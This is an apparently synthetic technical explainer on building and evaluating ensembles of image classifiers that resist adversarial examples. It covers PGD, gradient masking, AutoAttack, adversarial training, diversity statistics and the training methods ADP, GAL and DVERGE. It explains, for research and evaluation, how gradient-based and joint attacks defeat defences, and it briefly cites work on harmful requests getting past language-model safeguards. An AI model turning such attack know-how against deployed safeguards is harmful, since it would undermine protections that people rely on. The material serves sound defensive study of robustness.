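# Ensembles of robust classifiers against adversarial examples: building, mixing and testing them

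## Adversarial examples and the accuracy cost of resisting them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. Usually, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labelled the picture correctly now gives it another label, often with high confidence. Networks trained in the ordinary way nearly always fail like this. Researchers can train networks to resist such changes, but those networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

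An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction. Researchers have long used ensembles to raise ordinary accuracy, and since the late 2010s they have also built them to resist adversarial examples, hoping to recover accuracy on ordinary inputs without losing resistance to attack. Evaluating such an ensemble requires two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker may perturb each input within a fixed limit, and it means little unless the attack is also named.

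### Logits, losses and perturbation budgets

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁, z₂ and so on, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model's confidence margin on an input is the gap between its top two probabilities, here 0.420.

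Training usually measures how wrong the model is with the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct class. If the first class is correct in the example, the loss is 0.41. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel value whether a small increase or decrease raises the loss.

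Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as any valid image x′ within distance ε of x that the model misclassifies. The distance ε is the perturbation budget, and all points within it form a ball around x.

The shape of the ball depends on the norm used to measure distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Most experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 32-by-32-pixel colour images in 10 and 100 classes, or ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets, which lets an attacker change every colour value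 in a CIFAR image by up to eight steps. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by the full 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, so most changes within the ℓ∞ budget exceed the ℓ2 budget, though the ℓ2 budget allows larger changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracies measured under different norms or budgets are not comparable.

### Projected gradient descent

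To attack an image is to search its ball for the point with the highest loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular method, and despite its name it climbs. It starts at x, or at a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the loss gradient at the current point and moves uphill by a step size η. For an ℓ∞ budget it uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value goes up or down by exactly η. It then clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1. This clipping is the projection, written P here:

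x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign ∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y) )

The attack succeeds if the model mislabels the point it reaches. PGD is not guaranteed to find an adversarial example when one exists, so robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A better attack can lower the measured value.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

PGD is a white-box attack: the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The difference matters because some defences have gradients that are useless to an attacker, and so look robust without being so. The name for this is gradient masking, and the cross-entropy loss makes it easy to produce by accident. The gradient of that loss is

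∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ ∇ₓzᵢ, summing over the wrong classes i,

and every term fades as p_y approaches 1. Multiply the logits 2, 1 and 0 by ten and the model makes the same decision, but its top probability climbs from 0.665 to 0.99995. With a large enough multiplier the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, and PGD stands still. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in this condition, with zero gradients at almost every pixel. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough for PGD to give a much more accurate estimate.

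The strictest test is an adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the particular defence. Each new defence, ensembles included, then needs its own attack, and the results are hard to compare. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a self-adjusting step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever fewer than three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. The search then resumes from the best point so far.
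- Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant cancels out of the ratio, which removes the kind of masking described above. It aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- Targeted FAB also uses gradients, but looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

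AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an input as robust only if all four fail on it. Results on one gradient-masking defence show why the variety helps. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and APGD-CE alone lowered this only to 79.67%, which would have made it the best defence of its time. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered it to 47.99% alone, targeted FAB to 40.73% alone, and the four together to 40.22%. Across 49 deterministic models from recent papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. AutoAttack is still widely used, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of the main public benchmark.

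### Adversarial training and TRADES

The defence that has held up best under such tests is adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues put in its usual form in 2018. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training data. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss in each ball. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, state it as a min-max problem, which in the notation used here is

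min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where f_θ is the classifier, B(x, ε) is the ball and E is the average over the data. In practice the inner maximum comes from PGD. For every batch of training images, the program attacks the network as it currently stands, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. Ten attack steps mean ten extra gradient computations per update, which makes robust training of a large network very expensive.

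TRADES, a variant that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two kinds of error under attack. The model either gets the clean input wrong already, or gets it right but has a decision boundary running through the ball around it. Each kind of error has its own term in the training loss, and a parameter β sets the weight of the second. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the range of β in common use as 0, which is standard training, to the default of 6, which favours robustness. Each new value of β requires training another network from scratch.

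In Croce and Hein's tests on CIFAR-10, the 2018 adversarially trained model had an accuracy of 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack. The TRADES model, with the same architecture and a marginally smaller perturbation budget of 0.031, scored 84.92% and 53.08%, making it about two points less accurate on clean images but nine points more accurate under attack.

### How much accuracy robustness costs

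Bai and colleagues list a strong standard model and a leading robust one for each of the three datasets. The names are network architectures, and the robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack at the usual ℓ∞ budgets.

| Dataset and budget | Standard model | Clean | Robust | Robust model | Clean | Robust | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNet-152 | 98.50% | 0.00% | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 5.23 points |
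| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ResNet-152 | 91.38% | 0.00% | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 16.16 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ConvNeXt V2-L | 86.18% | 0.00% | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% | 7.26 points |

The zeros are exact, because AutoAttack found an adversarial example for every test image that the standard models had classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, the robust model misclassifies about 25% of clean images, nearly three times the standard model's error rate.

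*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or by a lower figure if an adaptive attack has found one. It generally includes only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop inside the prediction step, because defences that don't meet these conditions often hinder attacks without being more robust.

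The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench is a WideResNet-94-16 from 2024, trained with 300 million synthetic images. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second entry, MeanSparse, is a modified version of the same network. Its robust accuracy is 75.28% under plain AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader is still the WideResNet-70-16 in the table above. On ImageNet, a different Swin-L, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy, has narrowly overtaken the one in the table. MixedNUTS, an ensemble of one standard and one robust model, ranks sixth on CIFAR-10, third on CIFAR-100 and fourth on ImageNet. On all three, its clean accuracy is higher than that of every model ranked above it.

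The apparent loss of clean accuracy depends heavily on the standard model chosen for comparison. On CIFAR-10, the leading robust model trails RobustBench's own reference, a fairly small WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78% clean accuracy, by barely one point. On ImageNet, the leading robust model is more accurate on clean images than the reference, a ResNet-50 at 76.52%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from RobustBench with several kinds of standard model to correct for this. At the ℓ∞ budgets, the ten most robust models on each leaderboard trail the best standard model in clean accuracy by an average of 5.85 points on CIFAR-10, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet.

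Part of that gap exists because the standard models use newer architectures and extra training data. Bunzel also matched each robust model with a standard model of the same architecture, and the average loss was then 7.59, 17.47 and 8.52 points. These averages include old and weak robust models, and about half of the matches use a related architecture because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 average falls to 13.96 points, based on just ten models. Robust models lose accuracy by all of these measures, and the loss is largest on CIFAR-100. On each of the three ℓ∞ leaderboards, the model that comes closest to the best standard accuracy combines a standard and a robust network.

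Bunzel also points out that the newest model in RobustBench dates from 2024, so its standings may lag behind current research.

### Whether the cost is inherent

The best-known argument that robustness must reduce accuracy comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a classifier can be very accurate by pooling many weak clues, but an attacker can reverse all of them at once. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1, and an input has 10,000 features, each equal to 0.03y plus independent random noise with standard deviation 1. A single feature says almost nothing about the label. The average of all 10,000 still centres on 0.03y, but its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each feature by 0.06 against the label, a small fraction of its natural variation, the average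 centres on −0.03y and the same classifier is wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust classifier has to ignore these features and rely on whatever cruder signal is left.

The example applies to any classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear ones. After the shift, an attacked input of one class has exactly the same distribution as a clean input of the other, so no classifier could tell them apart. The example does require a budget large enough to carry one class onto the other. Photographs seem different, since a person looking at an image perturbed by 8/255 still sees the same object. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that images of different classes in the standard datasets lie more than twice the budget apart, so the balls of allowed perturbations around them never overlap and some function labels every ball correctly. On that view, the problem is how networks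 learn. According to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026), Ilyas and colleagues trace the conflict to features that predict the label well on clean images but break under small perturbations. Training only for clean accuracy does not discourage a network from using these features.

Other results blame models that are too simple. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites work by Javanmard and colleagues that establishes exact limits for linear settings. Nakkiran constructed a problem on which every linear classifier satisfies

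robust error + (clean error)^γ ≥ 1, for some γ > 0,

so that a clean error near zero forces a robust error near one. Nakkiran's own reading was that robustness needs a more complex classifier. Morris and colleagues supply the other half of that argument for two-class problems. They compare the best robust classifier with the best possible classifier on clean data, with no restriction on the form of either, and measure how far apart the regions are that the two assign to a class. That distance is at most a constant times √ε, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary between the classes is smooth. As the budget shrinks, the cost vanishes.

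For finite data, the theorem requires a number of training examples that grows like (1/ε) raised to the power Cd, where d is the number of input values and C lies between 1.5 and 3. For a CIFAR image at 8/255, even C = 1.5 gives a number with nearly 7,000 digits. This is a sufficient condition, and real images have far more structure than the theorem assumes, but the need for more data fits the leaderboard results. Between the 2018 model and the present CIFAR-10 leader, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% to 93.68% and robust accuracy from 44.04% to 73.71%, with a much larger network and hundreds of millions of extra images. Both could not have risen under a fixed trade-off between them. Much of the loss of accuracy at commonly used perturbation budgets therefore looks avoidable in principle, but nobody has yet found the data or the training method to avoid it.

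### Two ways of combining models

Ensembles can avoid some of that training expense by starting from existing networks. In a same-role (or "homogeneous") ensemble, all the members serve the same purpose, usually robustness, and the ensemble averages their outputs or takes a vote. This is mainly intended to improve robust accuracy, since a perturbation that fools one member may not fool the others, and the ensemble can then still output the correct label. It works only to the extent that the members fail on different inputs. Bai and colleagues describe the improvements from combining several robust models as incremental.

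A mixed ("heterogeneous") classifier takes a weighted average of the probabilities from one standard and one robust model to improve clean accuracy. The standard model should correct the robust model's mistakes on ordinary images, while the robust model should outweigh the standard model under attack, when the standard model is almost certainly wrong. With the CIFAR-100 pair in the table, the mixture could gain up to 16 points of clean accuracy if its predictions follow the appropriate model without outside information about whether an attack is under way.

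## Measuring whether ensemble members fail on the same inputs

A same-role ensemble can be more robust than its members only if they fail on different inputs. Researchers who combine ordinary classifiers had statistics for measuring overlap in errors long before anyone built ensembles against adversarial examples. Those statistics use only error counts, so they apply to attacked inputs as well as clean ones.

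### Counting shared errors

Run two members on the same inputs. Let a be the share that both classify correctly, d the share that both get wrong, and b and c the shares that only the first or only the second gets right. Three common statistics are:

disagreement = b + c

double fault = d

Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc)

Q is 0 if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to fall on the same inputs and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. The disagreement rate doesn't show how often both members fail. If they disagree on 20% of inputs, they may both be right on the other 80%, or both wrong. Double fault falls whenever the members get better, even if they become no more diverse. Q equals 1 whenever the second member makes all of the first member's errors, even if the first fails on 1% of inputs and the second on 40%.

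The correlation ρ between the two members' failures has a more direct use. If they fail on shares p₁ and p₂ of the inputs, then

double fault = p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

exactly, as Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) set out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of safeguards for language models. Two members that each fail on 40% of inputs fail together on 16% if ρ is 0, and on 28% if ρ is 0.5. Unless the two failure rates are equal, ρ can't reach 1, which makes it hard to compare between pairs.

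Kuncheva and Whitaker compared these statistics and several others in 2003, including some computed over a whole ensemble. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, Kuncheva and Whitaker found that diversity is only imperfectly related to ensemble accuracy. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) interpret the same work slightly more positively, saying that more diversity generally helps but that a stronger relationship requires a purpose-built measure.

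Three voting members show how loose the relationship can be. Suppose that each fails on 40% of inputs, and that the vote fails whenever at least two members are wrong. The result depends on how the failures overlap:

| Overlap of failures | Double fault, each pair | Disagreement | Q | ρ | Vote fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10% | 60% | −0.50 | −0.25 | 10% |
| Independent | 16% | 48% | 0 | 0 | 35.2% |
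| Worst possible | 20% | 40% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 60% |
| Identical | 40% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Suppose three members each fail on 40% of inputs, and the majority vote fails whenever at least two of them do. If their failures are independent, the vote fails on 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 35.2% of inputs. In the worst case, it fails on 60%. This happens if the inputs split into five equal groups, where members 1 and 2 fail on the first group, 1 and 3 on the second, 2 and 3 on the third, and none on the last two. In the best case, the vote fails on only 10% of inputs, because all three members fail together on those and exactly one fails on each of the rest.

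Every pairwise statistic in the table ranks the identical members as the least diverse, yet their vote beats the vote of the members with the worst overlap by 20 points. For three members, the vote's failure rate is the sum of the three pairs' double-fault rates minus twice the share of inputs on which all three fail. Pairwise statistics don't determine that share, so even if every pair is uncorrelated, the vote can fail on anything from 16% to 48% of inputs.

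### What independent failures would be worth

A Rashomon set is the set of all models of some type whose performance is within a small tolerance of the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove a result about majority votes among such models. Take an odd number k of members, and suppose that each misclassifies the perturbed input with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, then

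P(vote fails) ≤ ( 2√(p(1 − p)) )ᵏ

so the failure rate falls exponentially as members join. The three-member example satisfies this, but the bound is very loose there. With p = 0.4 and k = 3 it gives 94.1%, against a true value of 35.2%. The bound needs 45 members to drop below the 40% of a single member, by which point the true failure rate under independence would be about 9%.

Hsu and colleagues also prove a version for correlated failures. If no pair has a correlation larger than ρ in absolute value, then

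P(vote fails) ≤ v / ( v + k(½ − p)² ), where v = p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With p = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, this bound stays above 70% however many members vote. At the same p, it can fall below 40% only if ρ is under about 0.028. The bound is much lower for members that are already hard to fool. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, it approaches 5.3% as the ensemble grows. Neither version applies to networks with standard training, because a white-box attack usually fools nearly all of them on nearly every input, which puts p close to 1.

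The main problem is the theorem's assumption that the members fail independently when all of them receive the same perturbation. The attacker chooses that perturbation, and someone attacking the vote will look for changes that fool two members together, which creates the correlation the theorem rules out. Some images are also close to a decision boundary for every member, which correlates the failures without any effort from the attacker. Three members as robust as the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench, at 73.71%, would reach 82.9% by majority vote if their failures were independent. The incremental gains that Bai and colleagues describe suggest that real failures are far from independent.

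The vote can also do much better than the table suggests. The 40% figures might come from three separate attacks, each with its own perturbation for each image. To defeat the vote, an attacker needs one perturbation that fools two members at once, and there may be no such perturbation for any image. So if 40% is each member's true failure rate, the vote's failure rate can be anywhere from 0% to 60%. If 40% is only the rate one attack found, the true rates may be higher, and the vote could fail on more than 60% of inputs.

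### Diversity in the wrong-class probabilities

Deep networks make so few errors on their training data that there are few errors to diversify. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* that pushing the networks to make different errors would also greatly reduce accuracy. Their measure of diversity uses only the probabilities that each member gives to the wrong classes.

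For one input with correct label y, take member k's list of probabilities, delete the entry for y, and scale what remains to length 1 in the ℓ2 norm. Make these lists the columns of a matrix M. The ensemble diversity is

ED = det( MᵀM )

which is the squared volume that the columns span. It ranges from 0 to 1, and it reaches 1 only if the columns are all at right angles to each other. For two members it equals 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the columns. If one member gives three wrong classes the probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the other gives them 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the cosine is 0.2 and the diversity 0.96. If their lists match, it is 0. It is also 0 whenever there are more members than wrong classes, so with ten classes the measure is useless beyond nine members.

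Members with different second choices are meant to make different errors under attack, so that no single wrong label wins. Because of the scaling, though, a member that gives the correct class 99.99% probability counts exactly as much as one that gives it 40%. More seriously, Pang and colleagues compute the measure on the training inputs, and even if members' second choices differ there, one perturbation can still raise several wrong labels in several members at once.

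### Diversity in the gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, start from the attacker's side. If two members have similar loss gradients with respect to the input, a perturbation that hurts one will probably hurt the other. Writing gᵢ for member i's loss gradient at an input, they measure the alignment of each pair by cosine similarity:

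cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) = (gᵢ · gⱼ) / ( ‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖ )

For a larger ensemble they take the most similar pair, a quantity called coherence. The maximum is awkward to optimise in training, so they replace it with a smooth approximation, the Gradient Alignment Loss:

GAL = log Σ exp( cos(gᵢ, gⱼ) ), summing over all pairs i < j

GAL depends on the number of members as well as on their gradients. If all the gradients are at right angles to each other, GAL is log 3 (1.10) for three members and log 10 (2.30) for five. GAL values from ensembles of different sizes are therefore not comparable, so a report should also give the coherence.

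Kariyappa and Qureshi treat −1 as the ideal cosine between two members' gradients. *TRS* (2021) objects that exactly opposed gradients make the two models contradict each other, and uses the absolute value of the cosine, so that right angles are best. Opposed gradients can also make an ensemble look robust through gradient masking. If they are equally long, the gradient of the members' average loss is zero, and an attack that uses this gradient has no direction to follow.

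### Measuring transfer directly

The most direct approach is to make perturbations against each member and try them on the others. Let x′ᵢ be the perturbed version of x that an attack on member i produces. One useful definition of the transfer rate from i to j is

Tᵢⱼ = P( j is wrong on x′ᵢ, given that both are right on x and i is wrong on x′ᵢ )

The rates for all ordered pairs form a matrix that need not be symmetric. *TRS* counts the same events as transfers but divides by all inputs, so a robust member has low entries simply because attacks on it rarely succeed. The conditional rate removes that effect, but it is computed on a different set of images for each member.

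Published matrices need careful reading. Pang and colleagues print the remaining accuracy for untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, but the attack's success rate for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. High numbers are therefore good for untargeted attacks and bad for targeted ones. In *TRS*, the text and the figure caption contradict each other on which index is the attacked model and which is the tested one.

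What counts as low transfer is also a matter of judgement. Hsu and colleagues ran ten-step PGD at 8/255 against each of ten image classifiers that shared a pretrained network. Average accuracy fell from 97.27% to 43.95% on the attacked model and to 61.68% on the other nine. The other models therefore lost 35.6 points, two thirds of the attacked model's 53.3-point loss, yet Hsu and colleagues call this poor transfer. Attacks might well transfer less between models that have less in common.

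Yang and colleagues doubt that the determinant and the gradient cosine correspond well to shared vulnerability, and they propose a measure closer to transfer. They take an image x with label y and an unrelated image s. Within the budget around s, they search for the image x′ⱼ that makes a hidden layer of model j respond as it does to x. The result still looks like s to a person, but model j tends to classify it as y. Model i's loss for label y is low only if the same trick works on it. Averaging over images and layers, in both directions, gives

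d(i, j) = ½ E[ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, y) + Lⱼ(x′ᵢ, y) ]

A high value means the members share few vulnerabilities. However, the value has no upper limit and depends on how confident the models are. Multiplying a model's logits by ten can greatly raise the measured diversity without changing any of its decisions.

All these transfer measures use attacked images, where plain disagreement between models is also informative. Hsu and colleagues point out that on any set of attacked images, two models' error rates differ by at most the rate at which their predictions disagree. A second model that nearly always gives the same answers as the attacked one therefore can't do much better.

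Disagreement on clean inputs is a weaker guide. In tests on sparse decision trees, trees that disagreed more with the best tree on clean data tended to withstand attacks on that tree better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of six datasets. On the other two, some trees that agreed with the best tree on every clean validation input still withstood the attack.

### Why dissimilar gradients need smooth models

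A gradient describes the loss only near the point where it is computed. Two members can have gradients that are orthogonal at the clean image but nearly parallel at another point well inside the perturbation budget. *TRS* formalizes this with two bounds on transfer between models F and G.

The bounds below are for a targeted attack on F with an ℓ2 budget ε and target label t. Transfer means that both models are right on the clean input and both output t on the perturbed one. A model is β-smooth if moving the input a distance r changes its loss gradient by at most βr in length, so a small β means a smooth model. S_max and S_min are the largest and smallest cosine similarities between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. The upper bound is

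P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε² )

where ξ_F and ξ_G are the average clean losses, ℓ_min is the smallest loss either model has for label t on a clean input, and B is the greatest length of any gradient. It holds only while the denominator is positive.

The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment a single direction can have with both. It falls from 1 for parallel gradients to 0.71 for perpendicular ones, so the bracket shrinks only from 2 to 1.71.

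An example with invented numbers shows how strongly the bound depends on β. Suppose the clean losses add up to 0.2, with ℓ_min = 5, B = 2 and ε = 0.5. If β is 1, the bound is 7.3% for parallel gradients and 6.6% for gradients at right angles. If β is 10, the bounds are 40% and 25%. If β is 14, the denominator is negative even for gradients at right angles, so there is no guarantee.

The lower bound is

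P(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − ( ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α) ) / (c_G + ε) − ( ε(1 − α) / (c_G + ε) ) √(2 − 2S_min)

Here α is the largest share of attempts on which the attack may fail against F, and η_F and η_G are the clean error rates of F and G. The constant c_F is the largest value over all inputs of (m − ℓ_F(x, t) + βε²/2) / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, t)‖, where m is the lowest loss F has for any label on the perturbed input. The constant c_G is the smallest value of the same ratio for G, with βε²/2 subtracted instead of added.

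*TRS* summarises its lower bound on transfer as C − k√(1 − S_min), where C and k are positive and, as β rises, C falls and k grows. Similar gradients therefore guarantee some transfer between smooth models. As the models become less smooth, the lower bound falls and the upper bound rises, so the cosine similarity of their gradients constrains transfer less.

*TRS* also tests this on CIFAR-10, with an ensemble trained to have dissimilar gradients and nothing else. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a single full-size step along the sign of the gradient, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, but 0.0% against 50-step PGD, which recomputes the gradient as it moves, at half that budget. Adding a penalty for large gradients around each image raised the PGD figure to 50.5%. The contrast between the ensembles with and without this penalty supports the theory, but the result is far from a strong defence because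 the PGD budget of 0.01 is only about a third of the usual 8/255.

The bounds don't give a usable number for a real network because S_max, B and β are extremes over all possible inputs, and a test set is only a sample of them. The penalty in *TRS* also limits the length of the gradients, as a stand-in for β. The theory does establish that a low average cosine on clean images is not enough evidence of low transfer.

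### A measurement procedure

Two classifiers can fail on the same input even when the transfer rate between them is zero. Suppose two perfectly smooth classifiers label points in a plane, and one is right when the first coordinate is positive and the other when the second is. The input is (0.6, 0.6), and the attacker may move it a distance of 1. The best attack on the first classifier moves the point to (−0.4, 0.6), where the second is still right, and the best attack on the second likewise fails to transfer to the first. But a diagonal move of the same length, which no attack on a single member would find, lands at about (−0.11, −0.11), where both are wrong. Two wrong members are enough to defeat a vote of three. Diversity has still helped, since the attacker must move the point 0.85 to fool both classifiers and only 0.6 to fool one.

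Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities: whether the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when the attacker may reword them for each one, how often safeguards fail together on the same input, and how often an attack on the assembled system succeeds. They warn against substituting one for another. In a small example with trees, Hsu and colleagues searched exhaustively for perturbations that fooled up to ten trees at once. This joint attack harmed the best tree less than an attack on that tree alone did, but it harmed the set as a whole more. Defeating a vote is easier than fooling every tree, because the attacker needs to fool only a majority.

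For an ensemble of three or more image classifiers, the following order covers all three quantities, with images in place of requests:

1. Fix the norm, the budget and the test images, and record which members are right on each clean image. Put the same architecture, trained from several random seeds, through the same steps. Its shared failures are the level that a supposedly diverse ensemble has to beat.
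2. Run AutoAttack on each member separately and save the perturbed images. Compute each member's failure rate, the share of images on which the separate attacks defeat both members of each pair, and the transfer matrix, stating what each entry is a share of.
3. For each saved set, count how many members fail on every image. Report the double faults and correlations, and also the share of images on which one, two, three or more members fail, since pairwise figures leave that out.
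4. Attack members jointly. With three voters, search for one perturbation that fools members 1 and 2, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 3. Attack the ensemble's combined output as well, and repeat the counts from step 3 on the new images.
5. Try every saved perturbation on the assembled ensemble, and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. This gives the robust accuracy to report.
6. Compute the gradient cosines on the clean images and again at points along the attack's path. If the two sets of values differ much, the clean ones are of little use.

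The main advantage of the determinant and the gradient cosine is that they take little enough compute to use during training. For judging a finished ensemble, the joint attacks in step 4 matter most. If they succeed against the ensemble much more often than the perturbations from step 2 do, the transfer rates were low because the step 2 attacks were not designed to fool several members at once.

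## Training ensemble members to fail on different inputs

The determinant of the wrong-class probabilities, the gradient cosine and the loss on another member's perturbations all vary smoothly with the networks' weights, so training can add any of them to the cross-entropy loss. The aim is for the members to stay accurate on clean images but be vulnerable to different perturbations. The best-known such methods are ADP and GAL (both 2019), DVERGE (2020) and TRS (2021). None of them requires robust members, so the ensemble might keep the clean accuracy that is lost in adversarial training.

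Unless otherwise stated, the experiments below use CIFAR-10 and an ℓ∞ budget, and the ensemble averages the probabilities of its members, which are ResNet-20s (a small network). Many of the published results use a budget of 0.01 instead of the usual 8/255 (0.031). Ensembles that look fairly robust at 0.01 often have almost no robust accuracy at 0.03.

### ADP: different wrong classes

Pang and colleagues call their method adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. For each training image it minimises

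Σₖ Lₖ − α H(F) − β log ED

where Lₖ is member k's cross-entropy loss, F is the ensemble's average probabilities and ED is the determinant described in the last section. H(F) is the entropy −Σ Fᵢ log Fᵢ, which is largest when the probabilities are evenly spread.

The diversity term does nothing without the entropy term. ED depends only on the direction of each member's wrong-class probabilities, so the members can satisfy it while those probabilities shrink towards zero. Pang and colleagues prove that if α is 0, the best solution is for every member to give the correct class a probability of 1, as in ordinary training. With both terms, and a number of wrong classes that divides evenly among the members, each member should spread its remaining probability over its own share of the wrong classes, with no overlap. For K members and C classes, the probability p of the correct class then satisfies

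1/p = (α/K) log( p(C − 1) / (1 − p) )

With three members, ten classes and α = 2, as in the experiments, p is about 0.59. Each member would assign a probability of 0.137 to each of three wrong classes and zero to the other six.

Pang and colleagues found that ADP added only about 10% to training time, although Yang and colleagues later measured a doubling, from one hour to two for three members. With ADP, the ensemble's clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.22% to 93.44%, even though every member was less accurate by itself. Against ten-step PGD, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4% at a perturbation budget of 0.01, and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3% at 0.01.

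Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from the entropy term. With β set to 0, which removes the term that targets diversity directly, accuracy at a budget of 0.01 was already 43.2%. Including that term added only about five points. The entropy term also made the wrong-class probabilities more diverse than ordinary training did, so the β = 0 result isn't quite a test of training without diversity.

### GAL: different gradients

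Kariyappa and Qureshi minimise the members' average cross-entropy loss plus λ times the Gradient Alignment Loss. A larger λ increases robustness but lowers accuracy on clean inputs. The penalty depends on gradients, so each update requires differentiating twice. Yang and colleagues measured 7.5 hours of training, compared with one hour for an ordinary ensemble.

The method also requires a different activation function. ReLU outputs zero for every negative input, which leaves many exact zeros in the loss gradient. Products involving those zeros provide no training signal, so Kariyappa and Qureshi switched to leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

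The GAL experiments tested only black-box attacks. The attacker knew the architecture and the training data, trained a separate five-member ensemble, and used perturbations made against it to attack the target. At a perturbation budget of 0.03, the most successful attack reduced an ordinary five-member ensemble to 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble to 50.0%. At 0.09, the accuracies were 3.2% and 11.7%. GAL also lowered clean accuracy from 88.9% to 84.0%, a substantial loss even though the method was meant to avoid one.

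### DVERGE: training on other members' weaknesses

DVERGE uses the perturbed images x′ⱼ from Yang and colleagues' vulnerability measure. Each x′ⱼ looks like one image, s, but member j tends to give it the label of another image, x.

The obvious way to use the measure is to raise the other members' loss for the label of x on these images. That loss has no upper limit, though, so training could diverge. Yang and colleagues instead train each member i to give the images their true label, y_s:

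min over fᵢ of E[ Σ Lᵢ(x′ⱼ, y_s) ], summing over all members j other than i

There is no separate loss for clean images, because x′ⱼ is close enough to s that learning to classify one also teaches the other. The training loop is:

1. Train all the members on clean images in the ordinary way.
2. At the start of each further epoch (one pass through the data), pick a hidden layer at random.
3. For each batch of images x, draw a second batch s. For every member j, run ten steps of PGD with momentum to make the images x′ⱼ.
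4. Update each member once, on the images made from all the other members.
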